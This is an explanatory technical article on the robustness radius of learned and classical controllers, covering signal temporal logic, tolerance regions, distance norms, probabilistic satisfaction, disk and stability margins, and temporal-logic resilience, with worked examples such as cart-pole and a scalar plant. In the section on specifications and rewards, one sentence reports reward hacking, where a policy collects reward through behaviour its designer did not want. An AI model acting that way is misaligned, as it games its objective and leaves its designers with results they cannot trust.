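# The robustness radius of learned controllers: how far the environment can change before safety fails

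## Controllers, environment parameters and safety specifications

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. A learned controller, or policy, is produced by training rather than written by hand. It is usually a neural network, and its training usually takes place in a computer simulation of the machine. The simulation assumes certain physical constants, such as a mass, a friction coefficient or the gain of a motor, and the real machine's constants always differ from these by some amount. The robustness radius of a controller is the distance from the constants it was trained or designed for to the nearest values at which a stated safety requirement fails. Within that distance, the constants can change in any direction without violating the requirement. If the radius is small, a slightly heavier load may be enough to cause a violation. Work on the subject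 draws on control theory, reinforcement learning and formal methods, the part of computer science that deals with exact specifications and proofs.

### The control loop

The controller and the machine form a loop. At time step t, the machine is in a state sₜ, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The policy π maps this state to an action, aₜ = π(sₜ). The machine's physics then produces the next state, sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ, aₜ), where the transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state. The policy takes this new state as input, and the loop repeats. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Because starting states vary and transitions may be random, one policy on one machine can produce many trajectories, and one of them may be unsafe even if all the others are safe.

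The usual first example is cart-pole, in which a free hinge joins an upright pole to a cart on a frictionless track. In the version from Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, the state consists of the cart's position x and velocity, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity. The two actions push the cart left or right with the same fixed force, and the controller must choose one at every step, even when the pole is perfectly balanced. A run fails once the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise it stops after 500 steps.

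How the cart and pole respond depends on a few physical constants, called environment parameters. In *package fehu*, an OCaml port of the simulation that uses Gymnasium's values, gravity is 9.8, the cart's mass 1.0, the pole's mass 0.1, half the pole's length 0.5 and the push 10. The time step is 0.02 seconds, so 500 steps last ten seconds. None of the environment parameters is among the four numbers of the state, so the policy gets no direct information about them. Their values during training make up the nominal point δ₀. Any other setting δ is a deviation, and T^δ is its transition function.

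*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) shows how changing one environment parameter can make a controller fail. With a mass of 1 kilogram and a push of 10 newtons, the controller keeps the pole upright throughout. Raising the push to 20 newtons without changing the controller makes the pole swing past its limit and fall. Each push now moves the cart harder than the controller's tuning allows for, so its corrections overshoot.

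Reinforcement learning, the commonest way to train such a policy, works by trial and error. The untrained network runs in the simulator, a reward function written by an engineer scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. Over very many runs the algorithm pushes up the expected discounted return,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

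where R is the reward and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation runs over trajectories of the simulator, with the simulator's constants. Unless the engineer varies those constants during training, nothing in the objective bears on what happens at 20 newtons.

### The reality gap

Smaller errors of the same kind as the doubled push are hard to avoid. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, and attributes part of it to incorrect parameter values. Masses, inertias and friction coefficients are hard to measure precisely, and some of them change as parts wear and motors warm up. Simulators also rarely include batteries. A motor's torque scales with its supply voltage, so a draining battery lowers the maximum torque at every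 joint, and the policy's commands produce less motion than they did in training. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand, adds sources of error in the motors and gears: backlash (free play in the gears when the direction reverses), static friction, response delay and an inexact conversion of current into torque. Because of these errors, a command for 10 newtons may produce a different force.

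*Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a simulator with the wrong parameters from one that lacks a mechanism altogether. Only a wrong parameter corresponds directly to a deviation δ. If the simulator treats a robot's arm as perfectly rigid, no setting of its mass or friction will make the arm bend. Adjustable parameters can still approximate some missing mechanisms. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) multiply the steering and speed commands of a simulated car by adjustable factors to represent actuator problems in a real car. How well a constant factor approximates backlash or delay depends on the machine. The diagnostic in *Physical AI* is to replay one sequence of commands in simulation and on the hardware and compare the responses.

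Aljalbout and colleagues also distinguish the reality gap from what they call the performance gap, the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. The reality gap depends only on the two environments, but the performance gap also depends on the policy, so two policies from the same simulator can face the same reality gap and have very different performance gaps. They therefore hold that an exact copy of the real dynamics is neither achievable nor necessary, and that a policy can transfer successfully if it tolerates the differences. Determining how much difference a policy tolerates requires an exact definition of failure.

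### Signal temporal logic

For cart-pole, Zhang and colleagues write the safety specification φ as

φ = □( |θ| < C₁ ∧ |x| < C₂ ).

In the formula, the square means "always" and the wedge means "and", so the pole's angle and the cart's distance from the origin must each stay within a limit at every moment. The formula leaves these limits as symbols, but 12 degrees and 2.4 units are natural values because Gymnasium's rules use them.

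The notation is signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions on real-valued quantities over time. Its simplest formulas compare a quantity with a threshold. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these formulas, and three operators add time. "Always" (□) requires a condition to hold throughout an interval, "eventually" (◇) requires it to hold at least once in the interval, and "until" (U) requires one condition to hold until another becomes true at some moment in the interval. These operators can be nested. In an example from Maler and Ničković, who introduced the language, a signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value. After a trigger, its absolute value must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300, which is expressed by placing an "always" inside an "eventually".

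A formula like this is true or false of a trajectory, which is too coarse for many purposes: a pole that peaked at 2 degrees and one that peaked at 11.9 both pass. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, gave formulas in a related temporal logic a graded value instead. The STL version is the satisfaction value ρ, which is positive when the trajectory meets the formula and negative when it breaks it. Much of the literature calls ρ "robustness". Zhang and colleagues avoid that name in their 2023 paper, because they need the word for the controller, and the same choice holds here. The rules for ρ are recursive, so the value of a long formula comes from the values of its parts:

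| Formula | Satisfaction value at time t |
|---|---|
| μ > 0 | the value of μ at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | min{ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)} |
| φ or ψ | max{ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)} |
| □[a,b] φ | lowest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | highest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | highest value, over t₁ from t+a to t+b, of min{ρ(ψ, t₁), lowest ρ(φ, t₂) for t₂ from t to t₁} |

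Recorded data is sampled at discrete times, so the lowest and highest values are minimums and maximums over finite lists, as in *GradSTL* (2025).

A small calculation shows the rules at work. The limit |θ| < 12 is the same as 12 − |θ| > 0, so its satisfaction value is 12 − |θ|, and for the cart's limit it is 2.4 − |x|. Take an invented trajectory of five widely spaced steps:

| Step | θ (degrees) | x | Angle margin | Distance margin | Smaller margin |
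|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 11 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

"And" takes the smaller margin in each row, and "always" takes the lowest entry of the last column, so ρ = 0.9 and the trajectory is safe. Had the pole reached 13 degrees at step 3, the angle margin there would be −1 and so would ρ, however good the other four steps were. (A breach that falls between two samples escapes the calculation entirely.)

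The other operators work the same way. For "eventually, during steps 3 and 4, the angle is below 7 degrees", the values are −3.5 and 1, and ρ is the larger, 1. For "the angle stays below 12 until the cart passes x = 1", step 4 gives the highest value. The cart is then 0.5 beyond x = 1 and the smallest angle margin so far is 1.5, so ρ is the smaller of these two values, 0.5.

The value ρ = 0.9 comes from the cart's distance at step 4, although the pole seems closer to failing at step 3, because the minimum is taken over margins in different units, degrees and length. Dividing each margin by its limit puts them on one scale. The pole's margin at step 3 becomes 1.5/12 = 0.125 and the cart's at step 4 becomes 0.9/2.4 = 0.375, so ρ is now 0.125 and the worst moment is step 3. This kind of rescaling never changes the sign of ρ, but it does change the size, so the size of a satisfaction value means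 little without knowing the scaling.

### Specification and reward

A trained policy needs a safety specification as well as a return, because it can score well and still fail. In cart-pole, the policy earns +1 for every step, including the step on which it fails. One edition of the Gymnasium documentation sets the reward threshold for the 500-step task at 475, so a policy that drops the pole at step 480 in every run clears the threshold but always violates the specification. Another edition sets the threshold at 500, which rules out falls before the last step, but a fall on the last step still scores 500.

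Gymnasium offers a better reward, which gives 0 for each ordinary step and −1 for the step that ends in failure. Without discounting, a run then totals 0 if it was safe and −1 if it was not. But reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, so a policy that fails in one run out of a hundred averages −0.01, very close to the best possible score. Rewards are summed over time and then averaged over runs, and good behaviour can offset bad at both stages. The satisfaction value ρ instead depends on the worst moment of a trajectory. On the strict reading that Zhang and colleagues adopt, a controller meets its specification only if ρ is at least zero on every possible trajectory.

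Some requirements are also hard to express as a reward. Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a vehicle that must stop within the next 3 seconds. Their reward is a function of the current state, and a state made of positions and speeds does not include elapsed time. An engineer can add a timer to the state and write a reward that uses it, but each such requirement needs new design work. In STL, the condition is an "eventually" over the interval [0, 3]. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, add that rewards provide no guarantees and can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

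A specification can also be wrong. *Physical AI* describes a simulated insertion task whose success test checks that a part has reached the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. An STL formula that encoded this test would have the same flaw. The formula would still be precise, since anyone could compute whether a trajectory satisfies it and by how much.

### Changed physics and changed inputs

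"Robustness" has yet another meaning in machine learning, and it is probably the one that most readers have met. Adversarial robustness concerns small changes to a model's input, such as an image with a few altered pixels that a classifier then mislabels. Zhang and colleagues set this apart from their own subject, which is change in the dynamics of the system. In the notation of the control loop, the two cases are

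- perturbed input: aₜ = π(sₜ + ηₜ), and the next state follows T^δ₀;
- changed parameter: aₜ = π(sₜ), and the next state follows T^δ.

A perturbed input gives the policy a reading that is off by ηₜ but leaves the physics as it was in training. If one cart-pole reading is off by a degree, the policy may push left when it should push right, but it gets a correct reading 0.02 seconds later and can correct the error. If the push force is instead changed to 20 newtons, the readings stay accurate, but every action has the wrong effect for the whole run.

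Robustness to perturbed observations and robustness to changed dynamics need not go together. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated car to circle without crossing two walls, using a method from a study of safe reinforcement learning under perturbed observations. They describe this method as more robust than the standard version, but they still found changes to the car's dynamics that made it cross a wall. This evidence is only suggestive, because they did not measure how well the same policy withstood perturbed observations.

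Sensor errors can fall into either category. An error that stays constant through a run can be an environment parameter wherever in the loop it arises, so a sensor's fixed error can be treated as a property of the system, like the mass of a cart. Zhang and colleagues do this in their benchmark, where the environment parameters of an engine's fuel controller are the error factors of its air-flow and air-to-fuel sensors. A disturbance that an adversary chooses anew at each step is a different problem, with its own methods.

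## The tolerance region and the robustness radius

Each setting δ of the environment parameters gives a slightly different machine. Zhang and colleagues (2024) define tolerance over the whole family of these machines, all controlled by the same policy.

### The definitions

A member of the family is a system

M^δ = ⟨S, A, T^δ, I^δ, R⟩.

All members share the states S, the actions A and the reward R. The transition function T^δ and the distribution of starting states I^δ depend on δ, so a deviation can change where a run begins as well as how the machine responds. If M^δ‖π stands for this machine and the policy π running together, then:

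- The policy tolerates the deviation δ if M^δ‖π satisfies the specification φ.
- The tolerance of the policy is the maximal set Δ such that the policy tolerates every δ in it.
- M^δ‖π strictly satisfies φ if every trajectory it can produce has a satisfaction value ρ of at least zero.

With "satisfies" read strictly throughout, a single bad trajectory is enough for failure, however improbable it is.

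Each δ passes or fails on its own, so the maximal set is simply the set of all settings that pass, and there is only one such set. This is the tolerance region. Let Γ(δ) be the worst-case satisfaction value, the lowest ρ over all trajectories possible at δ. The region is then the set of all δ with Γ(δ) ≥ 0. (A value of exactly zero counts as a pass, which matters only at the edge.)

Earlier work on software also used largest safe sets. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* defines a system's robustness as the largest set of unexpected environment behaviours under which a required property still holds. In *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (2021), a perturbation is an extra transition, meaning a move between states that the designer's model of the environment left out. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that a designer still has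 to work out what each added transition means. Physical parameters remove much of that work, since a change such as "20 newtons instead of 10" needs no interpretation. Numerical parameters also have measurable distances between their values, which are needed to define a radius.

The definitions hold δ constant during a run. A battery that drains during the run moves the machine through a series of settings, and a policy may tolerate each setting on its own but fail as the settings change. For example, suppose two machines each have two state variables (p, q). At every step, the first replaces (p, q) with (2q, 0) and the second replaces it with (0, 2p). Either machine alone reaches (0, 0) within two steps. If the two updates alternate, beginning with the second machine's, the state (1, 0) goes to (0, 2), then (4, 0), and keeps growing fourfold every two steps.

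### From the region to a single number

In symbols, the robustness radius is

r = inf { ‖δ − δ₀‖ : Γ(δ) < 0 }.

The infimum, written "inf", is the largest number that none of these distances falls below. The definition uses it instead of a minimum because there may be no nearest violating setting, as the example below shows. The radius r is 0 if the policy fails at the nominal point and infinite if no setting fails.

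Zhang and colleagues pose the matching optimisation problem of finding the violating δ that minimises ‖δ − δ₀‖. They look for the smallest deviation because small deviations are more likely in practice, nobody designs a controller for arbitrarily large ones, and making a controller more tolerant is costly, so the nearest failures deserve attention first. Their search stays inside a chosen domain of settings, so it may not determine the radius. For the engine fuel controller in their 2023 benchmark, they found no violation anywhere in the parameter range that Toyota supplied. If the search missed nothing, the nearest failure lies outside that range, at an unknown distance.

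The radius r guarantees only that every setting closer than r is safe. It doesn't show in which direction the nearest failure lies, or whether the other directions are much safer. It also doesn't describe the shape of the region, which Zhang and colleagues point out can be non-convex or fall into separate pieces. In a non-convex region, two settings can both be safe while the one halfway between them fails. There may also be large safe areas beyond the nearest failure, which r doesn't reflect.

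### A plant with an exact answer

For a very simple machine, or plant, pencil and paper are enough to find the whole region. Let x be a position error that changes by

x(t+1) = x(t) + g·u(t) + w(t), with u(t) = −0.5·x(t) and x(0) = 0.

Here u is the controller's command, g is the gain of the actuator that carries it out, and w is an outside disturbance that can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. The nominal gain is 1, and the specification is that |x| ≤ 0.5 at all times. The controller in this example is a hand-written formula, but the definitions apply to any policy, however it was produced.

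Substituting the command into the plant gives x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t), where a = 1 − 0.5g. The worst disturbance adds 0.1 to the size of the error at every step. When a is positive it does so by always pushing the same way, and when a is negative by alternating. After t steps the largest possible error is therefore

0.1 · (1 + |a| + |a|² + … + |a|^(t−1)),

which climbs towards 0.1/(1 − |a|) as long as |a| is below 1. At the nominal gain a is 0.5, so the error stays below 0.2.

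The specification holds if 0.1/(1 − |a|) ≤ 0.5, which means |a| ≤ 0.8, or 0.2 ≤ 0.5g ≤ 1.8. The tolerance region is therefore the interval from g = 0.4 to g = 3.6, which is narrower than the range 0 < g < 4 in which the loop is stable. The nominal gain is 0.6 from the lower end and 2.6 from the upper end, so the robustness radius is the smaller distance, 0.6.

The gain 0.4 is safe because the error approaches 0.5 without reaching it. Every smaller gain fails, though it may take many steps. At g = 0.39, for example, the error can approach 0.513, but it cannot exceed 0.5 before the eighteenth step. Violating gains therefore come arbitrarily close to 0.4, but none is closest, which is why the definition uses an infimum rather than a minimum.

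The radius leaves out the direction of the change, which matters a good deal in this plant. An actuator can cause a violation if it loses more than 60 percent of its strength, but not if it gains 260 percent. At g = 2 the controller does better than at the gain it was designed for, because a is zero and each step completely removes the previous error. The worst error is then 0.1 instead of 0.2. An engineer who knew only that r = 0.6 might reject an actuator with twice the nominal strength, even though it would perform better.

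Radius and region can also rank two controllers differently. Suppose a second controller responds twice as strongly, with u = −x. Then a = 1 − g, and the same calculation gives:

| Controller | Safe gains | Width of the safe range | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.5x | 0.4 to 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| u = −x | 0.2 to 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The stronger controller's safe range is half as wide as the other's, but its radius is larger because the range is centred on the nominal gain. No controller of the form u = −kx has a radius above 0.8 here. Choosing the controller with the larger radius is right if the true gain is about as likely to be too low as too high, but wrong if actuators tend to be stronger than specified.

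The specification affects the radius as much as the controller does. If |x| ≤ 0.5 had to hold for only the first ten steps, the weaker controller would be safe at gains as low as about 0.34, and its radius would be about 0.66. A radius is therefore well defined only for a given specification, including the length of time it covers.

### How scaling changes the distance

The distance between two values of a single parameter is their difference, but measuring distance across two or more parameters requires deciding how much change in one counts as equal to a given change in another.

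CarRun is the system in which Zhang and colleagues illustrate this distance. A simulated four-wheeled car, modelled on MIT's Racecar, drives down an avenue between two boundaries. The boundaries are not solid, so the car can cross one without a collision, and only the specification registers the failure:

φ = □( |y| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂ ),

where y is the car's sideways position and v its speed. The environment parameters are two multipliers on the controller's commands, with the nominal point at [20.0, 0.5]. The first is a turn multiplier. The second is a speed multiplier in one part of the paper and a steering multiplier in another, which makes no difference to the arithmetic.

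The paper gives a normalised distance of 0.190 for the deviation to [16.566, 0.409] and 0.184 for the deviation to [15.136, 0.447]. Normalising divides each parameter's change by the width of that parameter's range. Without it, the distances would be about 3.4 and 4.9, almost entirely from the first multiplier, because its values are larger. Range widths of about 30 and 0.6, inferred from the arithmetic, fit both published distances, giving 0.190 and 0.185.

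The physics of the car does not determine the width of 0.6. An engineer who expected twice as much variation in the second multiplier would use 1.2, which would reverse the order of the two deviations. Changing the norm, the rule that combines the scaled changes d₁, d₂, … into one distance, can also reverse the order. The Euclidean norm is √(d₁² + d₂² + …), and the largest-coordinate norm is the largest of |d₁|, |d₂|, … A weighted Euclidean norm multiplies each square by a chosen weight before adding. Doubling a parameter's range has the same effect as giving it a weight of ¼.

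| Measure | [16.566, 0.409] | [15.136, 0.447] | Nearer to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multiplier's change, scaled | 0.114 | 0.162 | |
| Second multiplier's change, scaled | 0.152 | 0.088 | |
| Euclidean | 0.190 | 0.185 | [15.136, 0.447] |
| Largest coordinate | 0.152 | 0.162 | [16.566, 0.409] |
| Weighted, second range doubled | 0.137 | 0.168 | [16.566, 0.409] |

Neither deviation is a violation, since the lowest satisfaction values the search found there, 0.130 and 0.125, are both positive. Yet in the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues found a CarRun violation at a distance of only 0.156. If the search missed nothing at the two safe settings, CarRun has safe areas farther out than a known violation, which a radius cannot show.

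The scalar plant shows what the norm does to the radius itself. Let the limit on the disturbance be a second parameter W, with nominal value 0.1, and measure both changes as fractions of their nominal values. For gains up to 2 the largest error approaches W/(0.5g), so the specification fails as soon as W exceeds 0.25g. The edge of the region is now a straight line in the plane of g and W, and the distance to it depends on the norm:

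| Norm | Radius | Nearest point on the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.557 | gain −52%, disturbance +21% |
| Largest coordinate | 0.429 | gain −43%, disturbance +43% |
| Weighted, disturbance weight ¼ | 0.469 | gain −37%, disturbance +59% |

Tests that vary one parameter at a time would miss all three points. The gain alone can fall by 60 percent, and the disturbance alone can grow by 150 percent, but safety fails if the gain falls and the disturbance grows by a little over 43 percent each. The radius therefore depends on which parameters are on the list. Adding a parameter can shrink the radius, as it did here, but can never enlarge it, because every old violation remains at the same distance.

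Which norm to use depends on what the engineer knows. The largest-coordinate norm is suitable when a data sheet gives a tolerance for every component of, say, 10 percent of its stated value, since a radius above 0.1 then covers every combination within those tolerances. The Euclidean norm is suitable when the errors in the parameters are independent and normally distributed, and each is divided by its own standard deviation, since settings at equal Euclidean distance then have equal probability density. The argument that small violating deviations deserve attention because they are more likely holds when the scaling reflects how much each parameter really varies, but not necessarily when the scaling comes from the range someone entered in a simulator.

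Even with good scaling, the distance between two machines can be large when they behave much alike, a problem that Zhang and colleagues raised in 2023. In cart-pole, for example, doubling both the mass of the cart and the force of the push changes each by 100 percent, a Euclidean distance of 1.41 in relative terms. But the force divided by the total mass of cart and pole only rises from 9.1 (10/1.1) to 9.5 (20/2.1), so each push accelerates the cart about as much as it did in training. Zhang and colleagues propose using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Applied to the distributions of next states, it would put two machines close together when they behave alike. Such a distance is harder to act on, because a mechanic can check whether a load is 10 percent too heavy but has no instrument to measure the distance between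 two transition functions.

### Strict and probabilistic satisfaction

Suppose the disturbance w in the scalar plant has no hard limit and instead follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. A value above 0.5 on the first step is improbable but possible, and it breaks the specification. At every gain, including the nominal one, some possible trajectory therefore fails. Under strict satisfaction, the tolerance region is empty and the radius is zero. The same is true for any controller that faces such noise with a limit on x, so the strict radius cannot be used to distinguish a good controller from a useless one.

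Limiting the noise does not fully remove the difficulty. With the original disturbance and a gain of 0.39, a violation occurs only if the disturbance pushes in the worst direction at nearly full strength for most of eighteen steps. If nothing causes a real disturbance to follow this pattern, it might never do so in the machine's lifetime, but the possibility still limits the strict radius to 0.6. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the strict definition restrictive because it ignores the probabilities of a random system, and because guarding against extremely unlikely trajectories may not be worthwhile.

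The probabilistic alternative allows a small risk. Let p(δ) be the probability that a run at setting δ violates φ, and let ε be the highest acceptable level, such as 1 percent. The policy tolerates δ if p(δ) ≤ ε, and the radius becomes

r_ε = inf { ‖δ − δ₀‖ : p(δ) > ε }.

Raising ε never shrinks this radius. Setting ε to zero comes close to the strict reading, though it still allows violations that have probability zero.

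For the scalar plant with normal noise, a rough calculation gives a lower bound on the radius. The standard deviation of x rises towards 0.1/√(1 − a²), which is 0.115 at the nominal gain. The limit of 0.5 is then 4.3 standard deviations away, and the chance of being outside it at any given step is at most about 0.0015 percent. The chance of a violation in a run of 100 steps is at most the sum of these, 0.15 percent. With ε at 1 percent, the chance at each step must stay below 0.01 percent to keep the sum below ε, so the limit has to be at least 3.89 standard deviations away. That holds for |a| up to 0.628, or gains from about 0.74 to 3.26. The radius is therefore at least 0.25, compared with zero under the strict definition. The true radius is somewhat larger, because the sum counts a run more than once if it is outside the limit at several steps.

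Run length now matters even more than it did under bounded noise. The same sum at the nominal gain is 1.5 percent over 1,000 steps, so the calculation no longer certifies even the nominal point. A violation is certain at every gain over an endless run, so a probabilistic radius needs a time limit. It also needs the distribution of the noise, especially its rare large values, whereas the strict definition needs only the noise's limits. If the real disturbance has more extreme values than the assumed normal distribution, r_ε will be too large.

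In 2023 Zhang and colleagues suggested the expected satisfaction value as a more practical measure. An average is easy to estimate, but like the expected return, it can be high even when one run in a hundred is unsafe. A limit on the violation probability would catch this. The 2024 paper keeps the strict definition and leaves probabilistic guarantees to future work. The violating distances it reports therefore mark settings where a search found at least one bad trajectory, regardless of its probability.

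## Margins that can be calculated from a known model

An engineer who has the equations for both the machine and the controller can often calculate, without simulation, how much change the control loop withstands. The classical calculations are narrower in scope than the robustness radius because they assume a linear system and find only where it becomes unstable, meaning that it no longer settles back after a disturbance. Newer methods can handle temporal-logic specifications and neural controllers, but they take longer to run and usually give a lower bound instead of an exact value.

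### Gain, phase and disk margins

If a sine wave enters a stable linear system, a sine wave of the same frequency comes out, larger or smaller and shifted in time. For a full trip round the control loop at frequency ω, one complex number L(jω) records both effects: its size is the amplification and its angle is the shift, or phase. (Engineers write j for √−1.) Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, represent the mismatch between model and machine by a factor f that multiplies L, with f = 1 for a perfect model. The loop reaches the edge of instability when

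1 + f·L(jω) = 0

at some frequency, because a wave of that frequency then returns from its trip exactly as it started and keeps itself going.

The gain margin allows only positive real values of f, which make the machine respond more strongly or more weakly. The phase margin allows only values of size 1, which shift the wave without changing its strength, as a time delay does. Seiler and colleagues work through the loop

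L(s) = 25 / (s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10).

With s = jω and f = g, the edge condition splits into an imaginary and a real part:

10ω − ω³ = 0 and 10 − 10ω² + 25g = 0.

The first equation gives ω² = 10, and the second gives g = 3.6. The loop is therefore stable at every gain from zero up to 3.6 times the nominal gain. Its phase margin is 29.1 degrees at 1.78 radians per second, so the loop can tolerate an extra delay of about 0.29 seconds.

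Each of these margins assumes that the other quantity stays at its nominal value, and real machines don't behave that way. Measurements on many hard disk drives, which Seiler and colleagues plot against a simple design model, depart from the model in both gain and phase at high frequencies. The disk margin covers such combinations. In its symmetric form, f can be any complex number

f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α,

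and these numbers fill a disk around f = 1. Solving the edge condition for δ gives δ = 2(1 + L)/(1 − L), so the largest α that keeps a nominally stable loop stable is

α = min over ω of 2·|1 + L(jω)| / |1 − L(jω)|.

For the example loop this is 0.458. The disk extends from 0.63 to 1.59 along the real axis and reaches phase shifts of 25.8 degrees. The nearest destabilising factor lies on its edge and raises the gain by 23 percent while delaying the phase by 23 degrees. The gain increase alone reduces the phase margin by a fifth, even though it is well within the gain margin of 3.6.

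Seiler and colleagues give an example of a seventh-order loop that stays stable when its gain alone falls to 0.2 or rises to 2.1 times nominal, and that has a comfortable phase margin of 45 degrees. Yet a small change in gain and phase together makes it unstable. They warn that automated design over a rich class of controllers can produce such loops, since an optimiser may improve the gain and phase margins while making the loop less tolerant of combined changes. The warning seems relevant to neural networks, which are a very rich class of controllers. The same problem arises in a machine with several motors, because testing one loop at a time misses errors that occur in two loops together.

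For a neural controller, all of these margins require a linear approximation around one operating point, so they describe only small motions near it.

### The stability radius

The stability radius measures changes to the system's matrices directly. Suppose the closed loop follows ẋ = Ax, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. It is stable if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. An unknown matrix Δ changes A to A + BΔC, where B and C determine which entries Δ can reach. Guglielmi, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2016), in *Approximating the Real Structured Stability Radius with Frobenius Norm Bounded Perturbations*, define the radius as the size of the smallest Δ that destroys stability. If the entries of Δ can be complex numbers, the radius has a formula:

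r_C = 1 / max over ω of ‖G(jω)‖, with G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B.

I is the identity matrix, and ‖G‖ is the largest factor by which G stretches a vector. The maximum of ‖G(jω)‖ over all frequencies ω is the system's H-infinity norm. The formula holds because an eigenvalue reaches jω exactly when I − G(jω)Δ becomes singular. The smallest Δ that makes it singular has size 1/‖G(jω)‖, so the system tolerates the least change at the frequency where ‖G(jω)‖ is largest.

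But masses and stiffnesses are real numbers, and restricting Δ to real entries can change the answer greatly. One example is a lightly damped mass on a spring with uncertain stiffness, ẍ + 0.2ẋ + (1 − Δ)x = 0. The peak of |G| is about 5.03, so the complex radius is 0.199. A real Δ changes only the stiffness, and the system stays stable until Δ reaches 1, where no stiffness is left. The real radius is therefore 1, about five times the complex one. The dangerous complex Δ is close to 0.2j, which represents a spring force in phase with the velocity that cancels the damping. The complex radius is the relevant one if the real spring could have some unmodelled lag, but it is needlessly pessimistic if only the stiffness is in doubt.

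Real radii are also harder to calculate. At most frequencies G(jω) is complex, so the smallest Δ that makes I − G(jω)Δ singular is complex too, and a real Δ has to cancel the real and imaginary parts at the same time. A formula and an algorithm have existed since the 1990s for the case in which the size of Δ is measured by the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, but the algorithm takes too much computation for large systems. Guglielmi and colleagues instead use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which corresponds to Euclidean distance between parameter settings. They knew of no earlier method for the general problem, and theirs guarantees only upper bounds on the radius.

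For systems that move in discrete steps, x(t+1) = Mx(t), stability means that all eigenvalues of M lie inside the unit circle. Abuduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, use the corresponding complex radius,

d₁(M) = min over |s| = 1 of σ_min(sI − M),

where σ_min is the smallest singular value, the least factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. Eigenvalues alone can mislead here. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues at 0.5, far from the unit circle, but replacing its zero with 0.025 moves one eigenvalue to exactly 1.

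In the scalar plant with u = −0.5x, M is the single number a = 1 − 0.5g. At the nominal gain, d₁ is 0.5, which corresponds to a change of 1 in g. The loop is stable for gains between 0 and 4, and its stability radius is 1.

The safety radius of the same loop is only 0.6. At a gain of 0.3 the loop is stable, since a is 0.85, but the effects of past disturbances fade so slowly that they add up, and the error can exceed the limit of 0.5 in nine steps. Stability guarantees only that the error stays bounded, while the specification requires it to stay within 0.5. The stronger controller u = −x is stable for gains between 0 and 2, so it has the same stability radius of 1, but its safety radius is larger, at 0.8.

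### Temporal-logic resilience

Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, bring the specification into the calculation. Their systems follow x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + d(k), where f already includes any controller and each component of the disturbance d(k) is at most ε in size. The resilience from a starting state x is

ε*(x) = sup { ε ≥ 0 : every trajectory from x with disturbances up to ε satisfies φ },

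or zero if even the undisturbed trajectory fails. The supremum, written "sup", is the least number that no admissible ε exceeds. The specification φ is a formula of linear temporal logic over finite sequences, which counts steps where STL measures time.

Resilience differs from the satisfaction value ρ, which measures how far a finished trajectory lies from breaking the formula and does not depend on how the system amplifies or damps disturbances. The resilience of "φ₁ and φ₂" is the smaller of the two formulas' resiliences, as with ρ, but the resilience of "φ₁ or φ₂" can exceed both, unlike ρ. Saoud and colleagues give an example of a system whose next state lies exactly on the border between two adjacent boxes. The slightest disturbance can push the state out of either box, so each box alone has a resilience of 0, but a target made of both boxes has a resilience of 0.5.

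For linear systems the calculation is exact if the specification sets linear limits on the state at one given step, or at every step up to a given one. A disturbance at one step reaches later steps multiplied by powers of the system matrix, so the disturbances can move any coordinate by at most ε times a known sum of absolute values. Dividing the undisturbed trajectory's slack at each limit by the corresponding sum, and taking the smallest result, gives ε*. In an example from Saoud and colleagues, the matrix has rows (0.1, −1) and (−0.5, −0.2), the start is (−4, 6), and the first coordinate must be at least −3.5 after three steps. Without disturbances it is −3.184, a slack of 0.316. The disturbances can lower it by at most (1 + 1.1 + 0.61)ε = 2.71ε, so ε* is 0.117. For a box of starting states, checking the corners is enough if the specification is convex, meaning that any weighted average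 of two satisfying trajectories also satisfies it. An "eventually" formula is harder even for a linear system, and Saoud and colleagues offer only a lower bound or an approximation from sampled disturbances.

Nonlinear systems need approximation or a stronger solver. Saoud and colleagues studied a car that follows another and must reach a narrow range of gaps and speeds after four steps. A linear approximation of the dynamics gave a resilience of 0.0042. They then used an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions has a solution, to search for a violating disturbance at successive values of ε. This gave a resilience of 0.0121, nearly three times the linear estimate.

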